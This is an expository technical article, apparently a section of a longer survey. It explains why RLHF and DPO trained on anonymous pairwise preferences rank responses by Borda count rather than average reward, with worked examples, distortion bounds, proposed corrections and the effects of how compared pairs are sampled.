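The algebra is older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, find the equation linking the Borda count to predicted wins in Zermelo's work on chess, and report that Bradley and Terry, and separately Ford, rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that a Bradley-Terry model generated the choices, though the derivation doesn't need that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results on preference learning and Borda count for the case without hidden context.

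The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues has these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of responses, and annotators see every pair of distinct responses equally often.
- The data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each response any number.
- Given the hidden context, each choice is certain: the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and a tie counts as one half.
- The developer adds a penalty to the loss, (c/2) · Σ r(y)² with c > 0. The theorem also holds for c = 0 if a minimum exists.

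The fitted reward therefore ranks any two responses as the Borda count does. The penalty guarantees exactly one minimum, even if some response always wins. It adds to G a term proportional to t, which leaves G increasing, so the ranking is the same for any c.

The theorem covers annotators who follow a Bradley-Terry model, even though it assumes deterministic choices, because the hidden context can include their noise. Dong and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry annotator behaves like someone who adds random noise to the utility of each response and picks the higher total. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution. If the noise is drawn afresh for each comparison, the theorem applies unchanged to a mixture of Bradley-Terry types.

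Shirali and colleagues state the result for DPO as their Proposition 4.2. If the responses to a prompt are drawn from a distribution D, which need not be uniform, then as the number of records goes to infinity, π_DPO(y) / π_ref(y) ranks responses in the same order as their Borda count against opponents from D. Their proof sets the slope of the DPO loss to zero, as above, and uses no penalty, so it assumes that a minimum exists. This assumption is safe with Bradley-Terry types because every response then has some chance of beating every other. Gölz and colleagues note that once each response has won at least once against each other one, the pooled reward is finite and unique up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues prove the same ranking for a reward model with independent draws from any D, but only for responses that D can produce, so their theorem does not cover responses that annotators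 never see.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on synthetic data. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1, and its utility was a if a was below 0.8. Otherwise, the utility was either 2a or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average utility is therefore a throughout, so the highest numbers are best on average. The Borda count rises to 0.9 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45, because an alternative that is worthless half the time loses about half of its comparisons. The learned utilities followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average.

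### Why the Borda count and not another voting rule

Pooled records contain only the share of wins for each pair, which rules out many voting rules. Suppose two annotators rank three responses A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. If they instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, so the records are identical, although A has a first place only in the first case. No method can count first places from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for a response's position in each ranking, only the Borda count (up to rescaling) can work from pairwise shares alone.

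Some rules that don't use positions can also work from these shares, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many opponents they beat by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers in effect switch to this rule when they collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Each share of wins then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's total is the number of opponents it beat. In the election with five annotators, A beats both B and C by three to two, so training on the majority labels would put A first, whereas training on the individual votes puts B first. Keeping only the majority's choice also makes every label unanimous, so the fitted rewards stay finite only with a penalty or some other limit on training.

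### The order is fixed, but the magnitudes are not

The theorem determines which of two responses gets the higher reward. It doesn't make the rewards equal, or even proportional, to the Borda scores, which is why papers often describe the two methods as "Borda-like." The size of a reward gap depends on G, and therefore on D and all the other rewards. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so neither does the slope of G, and a Borda gap of 0.05 always implies a reward gap of at least 0.2.

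The gap can be far larger than that when a response almost always wins. If nearly all opponents drawn from D are one baseline response, with its reward set to zero, then G is close to the logistic function and the pooled reward is close to the log-odds of the Borda score.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, is a useful comparison. As Shirali and colleagues mention, its objective uses the Borda count itself. IPO's optimal policy is thus proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/β), if β stands for its KL coefficient too. With β = 1 for both methods, these are the odds of a response against the baseline, as a multiple of the odds under the reference policy:

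| Borda score | Pooled reward | Multiple under DPO | Multiple under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.89 | 2.09 | 8.1 | 1.48 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 1.63 |

A rise in the Borda score from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5 under DPO, and a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 multiplies them by 12. Under IPO, both rises multiply the odds by 1.11. A smaller coefficient would make all of IPO's multiples larger, but equal differences in Borda score would still have equal effects. IPO's target also stays bounded when annotators are unanimous, which was one of the arguments for IPO. So IPO and DPO rank the responses in the same order but can still produce very different policies.

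The order is that of π(y) / π_ref(y), not that of π(y). Take the five annotators again, with β = λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Ratio to reference | 1.04 | 1.41 | 0.30 |

B wins the Borda count and gains the most, but A remains the most probable response because it started far ahead. With both coefficients at 0.5, B would overtake it. As the coefficients approach zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, so *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) can equate RLHF without regularization with electing the response that has the highest Borda score.

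D need not match π_ref. If the developer samples both responses in every pair from the reference policy, each response's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer from the untrained policy.

### Short, medium and long summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the pooled reward and the average reward rank responses in opposite orders. Three equally common types of annotator judge a short, a medium and a long summary:

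| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type that mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. It beats the short summary 73% of the time with the first type of annotator, 5% with the second and 73% with the third, for an average of 50.3%. By symmetry, it also beats the long summary 50.3% of the time, while the short and long summaries split evenly. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count by a very small margin, and its pooled reward is 0.013 higher than that of the other two.

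With a uniform reference policy and β = λ = 1, the optimal policies are as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| Best policy for the average reward | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion," since DPO ranks highest the summary that nobody strongly wants. The term describes the ranking correctly, but medium summaries gain only 0.3 percentage points over the reference policy. The bigger effect is that the strong preferences for long and short summaries almost disappear from the pooled reward. This is clearer with the coefficients lowered to 0.1, where the best policy for the average reward would write a medium summary less than 2% of the time, while the RLHF and DPO policies would write one 36% of the time.

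The order also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were 5% smaller, medium would win only 49.9% of its comparisons with either rival, and both methods would rank it last, as ranking by average reward does. Scaling all the rewards by the same factor never changes which response has the highest average, but it does change how consistently people choose the response they prefer, and therefore how often each response wins.

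A Bradley-Terry model fits this mixture perfectly. The log-odds around the loop are 0.013, 0 and −0.013, which sum to zero, so a reward of 0.013 for medium and 0 for the others predicts every pooled share exactly. Testing the fit would not show a developer that two thirds of the annotators care a great deal about length, because the pooled records look as if they came from one person who barely cares about it.

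## How the Borda ordering differs from average reward

The Borda count can rank responses differently from the average reward because the logistic function σ compresses large reward gaps. Let Δ be an annotator's reward gap between two responses, and Δ̄ the average gap over all annotators. The choice frequency in the pooled records approaches the average choice probability, E[σ(Δ)]. For a Bradley-Terry fit to recover the average reward, it would have to approach σ(Δ̄) instead.

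### Disagreement shrinks the pooled gap

Shirali and colleagues estimate the difference by expanding the logistic function around the average gap:

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ).

The first-order term is zero because deviations from an average cancel. The second derivative, σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)), is negative for positive z and positive for negative z, so disagreement pulls the pooled share towards one half. Its magnitude never exceeds 0.097, so the correction is at most about 0.05 times the variance.

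In each row below, the average gap is 1, so σ(Δ̄) is 0.731. Where a row lists two gaps, half of the annotators have one and half have the other.

| Annotators' gaps | Variance | Share by the expansion | Actual share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| −2 and 4 | 9 | 0.322 | 0.551 | 0.20 |

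The fit loses little when the gaps stay on the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve. In the last row, the annotators disagree strongly and the fit loses four fifths of the average gap. The expansion also fails there, because it predicts that most annotators would choose the other response.

A smaller gap can still have the right sign, and wide disagreement alone doesn't change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward and the average reward rank responses identically if annotators' rewards scatter around the average in the same way for every response, and independently between responses. The proof also needs the mild condition that even a small advantage in average reward changes some choices. The share of wins between two responses then depends only on the gap between their averages. The scatter can be uniform or normal, for example. The two rankings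 can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count in terms of percentiles. If annotators always choose the response they like better, and each response is compared with others drawn uniformly, then a response's Borda score is its percentile within each annotator's own rewards, averaged over annotators. Percentiles compress extreme likes and dislikes, because an annotator's favorite response ranks at the top whether they like it slightly more than the next one or far more.

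Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda and average-reward rankings can differ even when the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair. In the earlier election with five annotators, for example, a majority preferred the response with the higher average reward in every pair, but B won the Borda count with only the second-highest average.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

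Shirali and colleagues give an example with two responses, y1 and y2. All annotators have a reward of 0.5 for y1. For y2, 90% of the annotators have a reward of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and have a reward of −10. The average reward is 0.5 for y1 and −0.1 for y2.

The majority chooses y2 only 62% of the time, because its reward gap is just 0.5, and the minority almost never chooses y2. So y2 wins 0.9 × 0.62 = 56% of the pooled comparisons. The Borda formula counts a response's comparison with itself as one half, which gives scores of 0.47 for y1 and 0.53 for y2. RLHF and DPO fit a reward gap of 0.24 in favor of y2, although the average gap is 0.6 in favor of y1.

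With an even reference policy and β = λ = 0.1, both methods would produce y2 92% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward would produce it about 0.2% of the time. If the minority's reward for y2 were −100 instead of −10, the records would hardly change, because this group already chooses y1 in 99.997% of comparisons. Only a larger minority could change the outcome, and it would have to exceed about 20% of annotators for y1 to win most of the pooled comparisons. The average reward is higher for y1 once the minority exceeds 4.5%.

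Shirali and colleagues find a similar disagreement in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards for the four possible answers. The Borda count, with uniformly drawn opponents, ranked the third answer highest, although it was no group's favorite. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" highest. The example shows that the two rankings can differ when rewards are estimated from real answers. However, it doesn't involve a language model, and it treats everyone with the same political leaning as one type.

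### How much average utility the Borda count can lose

Gölz and colleagues bound the loss across all possible populations. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The choice sharpness κ determines how reliably people choose what they like. At κ = 5, an annotator comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the worst 0.7% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest available average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest.

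Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. For this case, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

ρ = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

if each annotator provides one comparison and there are many responses. If annotators provide several comparisons each, the bound still applies to a large class of methods. These are the methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other by majority vote: with m responses, they give it a probability of at most 1/m. The Borda count belongs to this class.

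An example shows where the bound comes from. Let κ = 5, and suppose that 2.5% of the annotators have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. The remaining annotators have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every other response. The small group chooses a almost every time, and the large group chooses against it 51% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The average utility of a is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times that of any other response, but the records don't distinguish a from the others, so a method can only pick at random and, with many responses, will usually pick wrong.

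Borda's distortion is at most ρ². Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which it is well above ρ. For large κ, it is at least about κ, which is twice the general bound.

| κ | Lower bound for any method (ρ) | Borda's distortion is at least | Borda's distortion is at most (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a distortion of exactly ρ. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's responses, instead of fitting a reward. Such a policy may have to mix several responses, for example when majority votes form a cycle.

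The proofs of both upper bounds replace the logistic curve with straight lines. Let t = κ/4, the slope of σ(κd) at d = 0, and let c = σ(κ) − ½, the slope of the straight line from d = 0 to d = 1. For positive d, the curve lies below the steeper line and above the shallower one. For negative d, the order is reversed. It follows that for every annotator

σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ t · u(x) − c · u(y).

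The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it survives averaging over annotators, which the logistic function does not. With U for average utility,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ t · U(x) − c · U(y).

Exchanging x and y gives the matching lower bound, c · U(x) − t · U(y).

For Nash learning, let x* be the response with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with x*, so 0 ≤ t · U(Nash) − c · U(x*), and U(x*) / U(Nash) is at most t/c = ρ.

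The Borda winner b needs two steps, because it does well against opponents drawn from D and may lose to x* directly:

- Borda scores average one half under D, so b scores at least one half. If U(D) is the average utility of the opponents, then 0 ≤ t · U(b) − c · U(D), and U(D) is at most ρ · U(b).
- The score of b is at least that of x*, so t · U(b) − c · U(D) ≥ c · U(x*) − t · U(D).

Substituting the bound on U(D) into the second inequality gives U(x*) ≤ ρ² · U(b).

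These guarantees also apply to leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues give Chatbot Arena as an example, where the top-ranked model could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on which utility counts as zero. If we rescale the majority example so that its rewards run from 0 to 1, κ is 11 and the average utilities are 0.95 for y1 and 0.90 for y2. The ratio between them is only 1.06, even though a tenth of the annotators find y2 offensive. In the population where every pair ties, the ratio is 2.5, but the difference in average utility is just 0.015. Nash learning would also choose y2 in the majority example, since y2 wins 56% of the time, so its better worst-case guarantee doesn't make it sensitive to a minority's strong preferences.

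### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Suppose everyone prefers y2 by 0.24. Then y2 again wins 56% of the comparisons, so the pooled records have the same distribution as in the earlier example, where the majority's preference was mild and the minority's was strong. But now the average reward favors y2. A method that receives only anonymous comparisons can't tell the two populations apart, so whichever ranking it returns disagrees with the average reward for one of them.

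Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for annotators who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend it to every choice model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the reward gap. Their simplest proof dilutes the population:

1. Take any population and multiply all its rewards by a large number γ.
2. Let this population make up a fraction 1/γ of a new one, and fill the rest with people who are indifferent between all responses.
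3. The average rewards stay the same, because the factor γ and the fraction 1/γ cancel.
4. As γ grows, almost every record comes from someone indifferent, and the data approach coin flips.

With γ = 100 in the majority example, 0.9% of annotators prefer y2 by 50, 0.1% prefer y1 by 1,050, and 99% are indifferent. The average gap is still 0.6 in favor of y1, but y2 wins 50.4% of the comparisons. We could start from a population with any ranking and end up with comparisons that split close to 50/50. Therefore, no number of records chosen from the average rewards alone is enough to do better than chance for every population.

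This rules out fixing DPO with a better loss on the same data. Developers need to know something about which choices belong together.

### Two labels from the same person

Two choices by the same person give some information about disagreement among annotators. Suppose half of the annotators have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2 in favor of y2, as in the third row of the first table. Pooled records favor y2 69% of the time. If all annotators were alike, two independent choices by one person would both favor y2 in 0.69², or 48%, of cases. With this mix of annotators, both favor y2 in 51% of cases, because someone who chose y2 once is more likely to belong to the half that prefers it.

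Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate the variance term. Let J₁ be the probability that a person picks y2 twice, and J₂ the probability that they pick y2 and then y1. The estimate is

Var(Δ) ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(Δ̄)².

The numerator is the variance of the choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it to the scale of rewards. The corrected version of DPO puts the estimate into the second-order expansion, with the implicit reward gap in place of Δ̄, and uses the result as the predicted choice probability. In the example, ordinary DPO fits a gap of 0.80 and the corrected version fits 1.01, while the true average is 1.

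The developer needs pairs of choices made by the same annotator, possibly on different prompts, and trains a model to predict both choices together. Annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice, because the developer then applies the model to a comparison paired with itself. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model generalizes to this case.

The method works poorly when preferences are strong. In the majority example, the variance of the gaps is 10.9, but the formula gives 0.67 at the true average gap, because a person with a gap of 5 and a person with a gap of 10.5 both choose their preferred response almost every time. Training that starts from an even reference policy would then settle on a gap of 0.28 in favor of y2, which is further from the true average gap than the uncorrected 0.24.

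The correction did better in a synthetic experiment by Shirali and colleagues. They arranged 40 possible responses in a circle and gave three equally common types different favorites, with the average reward highest near the two outer favorites. DPO preferred the responses in the middle, while the corrected version preferred the outer ones, where the average reward was highest. Multiplying the variance term by more than the theoretical factor of 1 brought the corrected version even closer to the best policy, possibly because the variance estimate is too low when preferences are strong.

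### Labels from every type, and longer rankings

A developer can recover the average reward exactly with more information about who made each judgment. Suppose there are n equally common types and one person from each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues propose keeping only the unanimous judgments. If the types choose independently, the odds that all of them pick y2 rather than all picking y1 are the product of the individual odds. The log-odds are then the sum of the individual reward gaps, which is n times the average gap. Training DPO on the unanimous judgments, with the implicit reward gap multiplied by n, therefore gives the best policy for the average reward.

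If one type has a gap of 4 in favor of y and another has a gap of 1 in favor of y′, both pick y in 26.4% of cases and both pick y′ in 1.3%. The ratio is about 20. Its natural logarithm is 3, and half of that is 1.5, the average gap. The developer discards the other 72% of cases, in which the two types disagree.

The share of judgments wasted grows quickly with the number of types. If we treat the majority example as ten types, nine of them mild and one strongly opposed to y2, the unanimous records favor y1 by about 400 to 1, but a panel of ten agrees only about once in 6,400 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy, and that always leads to the right policy, must ignore every judgment with disagreement. As a practical alternative, they propose fitting a separate reward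 model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the data before running DPO. This uses all the judgments but requires training and storing a model per type.

Rankings of three or more responses are another option. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that such rankings identify users' underlying preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete, while pairwise comparisons from unlimited users with limited data from each do not. A ranking links several choices by one person, so complete rankings can separate groups of annotators whose pairwise shares are identical, even when the data doesn't record who each annotator is. Chidambaram and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that infers the types of annotator from the data and trains a model for each. The identifiability result concerns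 unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many rankings a developer would need.

### Is average reward the right goal?

Shirali and colleagues give a formal argument for average reward. Choices determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a sensible way of combining them should give the same ranking after we add 10 to all of one type's rewards. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type fails this test, because the added 10 can change which type is worst off. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums pass, and equal weights give the average.

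The argument covers only rules that score a response from its own rewards. The Borda count also uses the rewards of competing responses, and it passes the test too. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their models to minimize the largest regret of any type, and this goal also passes. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy that suits it best, so a constant added to all of that type's rewards cancels.

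Average reward also depends on comparing rewards between people. In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's reward gap depends on how consistently they choose. A careful annotator who picks y2 99% of the time has a gap of 4.6, and a hurried one who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1, but they may care equally about the answer. Average reward gives the careful one more than four times the weight. It also lets a very small group decide the result, since 1% of annotators with a gap of 50 outweigh the other 99% with a gap of 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues think the Borda count underweights the low-income students in their college example, but also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous."

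The Borda count limits this influence, since no comparison can count for more than one win. It needs only anonymous pairwise choices, and it ranks responses in the same order as average reward when people disagree equally about every response. These are good reasons to prefer it for a developer who doubts that reward gaps measure how much people care. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question, in which a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

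### Incentives to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections. They take this from the voting literature and don't test it on trained models, but the five annotators show how it works. When everyone answers truthfully, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Suppose two of the three people who favor A falsely choose C over B whenever they see that pair, but answer truthfully about A. B drops to 5 points, C rises to 4, and A wins.

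To do this deliberately, annotators need some idea of how others will choose and enough votes to matter. A paid contractor who labels a small part of a large dataset has little of either, but an organized group of users who rate a public chatbot could have both. Methods that aim for the average reward can also be manipulated. If a developer infers the strength of people's preferences from their consistency, someone who mildly prefers y2 can exaggerate that preference by choosing y2 every time.

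## How the choice of compared pairs changes the result

Unlike a response's average reward, the pooled reward r̂ usually depends on how often annotators compare each pair, even if the data are unlimited and include every pair. When a developer draws responses from a different distribution D, the Borda scores change, and the ranking that RLHF and DPO learn can change with them. Collecting more data from the same D only brings both methods closer to the ranking for that D.

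The pair distribution has no effect if one Bradley-Terry model fits all the pooled shares, as in the earlier example with short, medium and long summaries. The reward that predicts every share correctly then minimizes the loss however often each pair appears. If no reward fits every pair, r̂ is a compromise that fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. RLHF and DPO reach the same compromise because their losses are equal on every record. Changing the pair distribution therefore changes both optima in the same way, as long as the reward model and the policy can represent any reward.

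### When a third response decides between two others

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with two equally common types of annotator:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the pooled records, y1 wins 49.8% of its comparisons with y2 and 57.5% of those with y3, while y2 wins 52.0% of its comparisons with y3. So y2 narrowly beats y1 when annotators compare them directly, but y1 beats y3 more often than y2 does.

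Let d be the probability of drawing y3, and let y1 and y2 share the rest equally. Then

Borda(y1) − Borda(y2) = 0.0545 · d − 0.0021 · (1 − d).

The first term is y1's advantage against y3, and the second is y2's advantage in direct comparisons. They cancel at d = 0.037. Below that value y2 has the higher Borda count, and above it y1 does. The next table shows the effect on the fitted rewards and on the optimal policy, with an even reference policy and β = λ = 0.1:

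| Share of y3 in the draws | r̂(y1) − r̂(y2) | Odds of y1 against y2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.004 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.067 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.197 | 7.2 |

The change of leader between 0.02 and 0.04 barely changes the policy because the two responses are nearly tied there. Larger shifts in sampling change it more. The best policy for the average reward would have odds of 0.007 in every row.

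When pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted rewards are about 0.10 for y1, 0.03 for y2 and −0.13 for y3. Each type has a strong preference between y1 and y2, with gaps of 5 and 6, but these preferences are opposed and mostly cancel in the pooled records. The remaining difference is small enough that a modest change in the choice of pairs can reverse it.

As in the summary example, the result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were half as large, y2 would win 51.4% of its comparisons with y1, and y3 would have to make up 93% of the draws before y1 took the lead.

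### How often the order changes in survey data

To see whether this happens outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Respondents had picked one answer to each question rather than comparing pairs, so the researchers had to estimate the rewards. As in their electric-vehicle example, they treated everyone with the same party leaning as one type. They assumed that the probability of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A group's reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the share of the group that picked it, up to a constant. These rewards let them compute Borda scores for any distribution D.

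For 306 questions (20%), departing from uniform draws could reverse the Borda order of two answers while still giving every answer some chance of appearing. In 136 of these, the top answer could change as well. In half of the 306, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from uniform was enough to reverse the order. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With four answers, a distance of 0.23 could mean drawing one of them 48% of the time instead of 25%.

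On the electric-vehicle question, a distance of 0.2 was enough to change the top answer. But on most questions in the surveys, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the groups often answered so similarly that a single reward function would have been enough.

The 20% figure is the share of rankings that a change in sampling can reverse, not the share that a typical change would reverse. The search picked the most effective change for each question and also counted reversals between answers that were almost tied.

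### New responses and near-duplicates

Adding a response to the comparisons also changes D. Shirali and colleagues start with only y1 and y2, with the same rewards, and y2 leads narrowly. They then add a third response that both types give a reward of 2. Neither type likes it best, and y2 still has the highest average reward. But y1 beats the third response 86% of the time, while y2 beats it only 63% of the time, because type A likes y2 even less than the third response. With uniform draws, the Borda score is now 0.62 for y1 and 0.55 for y2. At β = λ = 0.1 and with an even reference policy, both methods would make y1 about 24 times as probable as y2, whereas the two were almost equally probable before.

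Voting theorists say that such a rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third candidate should not affect the order of the other two. If all annotators shared one reward function, though, comparisons with the third response would help to estimate the gap between y1 and y2. In this example, those comparisons pull the estimate away from the average reward.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect. In the earlier election, three annotators ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B won the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of A, and annotators are indifferent among the four versions. With uniform draws from the six responses, A scores 0.53 and B 0.52, so A wins. Adding three paraphrases of B instead would also make A win. B had led because it beat C every time, and in both cases C makes up a smaller share of the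 opponents than before.

This matters for language models because they may generate many similar candidate responses. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an existing response barely changes the fitted rewards, and the copy receives nearly the same reward as the original. They measure closeness by the distance between the responses' embeddings (vectors of numbers that represent them) and assume that each annotator's reward changes gradually with this distance. They prove that the usual reward-model loss with a penalty is not robust in this sense. Noise does not cause this failure, because their definition assumes that the pooled shares are exact.

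Their remedy is to weight each response by the fraction of the embedding space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and to multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. After the researchers add a close copy of that response, the two versions have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, which add up to roughly the original weight. The weights of the other two responses change little.

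The weighted fit ranks responses by their Borda count against opponents drawn according to these weights. The same weights would work for DPO. The developer still has to choose a distribution of opponents, but now does so by choosing the embedding and the boundaries of the space, instead of leaving it to whichever responses are in the data.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris." OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art on a version with added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that one prompt with simulated annotators doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers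 to this prompt may not fall into such distinct groups.

### Pairs that are not independent draws

Developers sometimes draw the two responses in a pair from different distributions. They may compare a new model's response with an old model's, or pair responses from models of similar strength. The Borda result then doesn't hold in general, although RLHF and DPO still share an optimum.

The fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its observed wins. Let μ(y′ | y) be the probability that y′ is the opponent when y is in the pair, and define

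G_y(t) = Σ μ(y′ | y) · σ(t − r̂(y′)), summed over the opponents y′.

At the minimum, G_y(r̂(y)) equals the share of y's comparisons that y wins. The Borda proof worked because independent sampling makes G_y the same increasing function for every y. With other pair distributions, G_y can differ between responses, so a response that wins more often only because its opponents are weaker can still have the lower reward. Gölz and colleagues point out that without a distribution D, there is no standard Borda count to compare with.

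The identity L_DPO(π) = L_RM(r_π) holds for each record, so it holds for any μ. Both methods therefore reach the same optimum, even when that optimum does not follow the Borda count.

Taking the opponents' strength into account is useful when one reward function explains all the choices, but when people disagree, it can let the developer's choice of pairs decide the winner. In the earlier voting cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the developer almost never shows annotators C against A, A's fitted reward is about 0.69 above B's, and B's is about 0.69 above C's. A then comes first and C last, although C beats A. If A against B is the rare pair, B comes first, and if B against C is the rare pair, C comes first.

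### A chain with unbounded distortion

Gölz and colleagues extend this idea to a chain of responses a1, a2, a3, .... Annotators choose each response over the one before it more than half the time, but its average utility is lower. The annotators fall into three equally common types, all with a utility of 1/3 for a1. With each new response, utility drops to zero for the type that liked the previous one best and rises a little for the other two. The two gains together are smaller than the loss, but the new response can still win more than half of the comparisons because the logistic function compresses the large loss.

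With a choice sharpness κ of 5, their formulas give these values for the first four responses:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Share of wins over the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| a2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| a3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| a4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

In direct comparisons, a1 would beat a4 56% of the time. In this construction every pair appears, but almost all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain. The last response has just one frequent opponent, which it usually beats, so its fitted reward must be higher than that opponent's. The same argument applies to the pair before it, and so on back to a1. The fitted rewards therefore rise along the chain while average utility falls.

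If the KL constraint allows every policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the last response. That response's average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer, so the distortion, 1/3 divided by that utility, grows without limit for any κ. DPO's optimum approaches the same response as β goes to zero. By contrast, with independent draws and κ = 5, the Borda count's distortion is at most 6.42.

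Although the ratio is unbounded, average utility can fall by at most 1/3 in this example. The example is also a worst case that requires a specific combination of preferences and compared pairs. Still, uneven pairing is common in practice. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and a developer who tests each model mainly against its predecessor would produce pairs even closer to the chain.

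### When the reference policy rarely produces the responses in the data

Independent draws don't protect against another problem, which arises when D differs sharply from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. With κ = 5, their construction gives the following:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the minority (6.3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the majority (93.7%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
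| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Share of wins against c | 4.8% | 6.9% | – |

Annotators choose a over b 69% of the time, and a has three times b's average utility. But b does slightly better than a against c because of the minority that strongly prefers b. If c makes up more than about 90% of the draws, the comparisons with c outweigh the few between a and b, and b gets the higher fitted reward.

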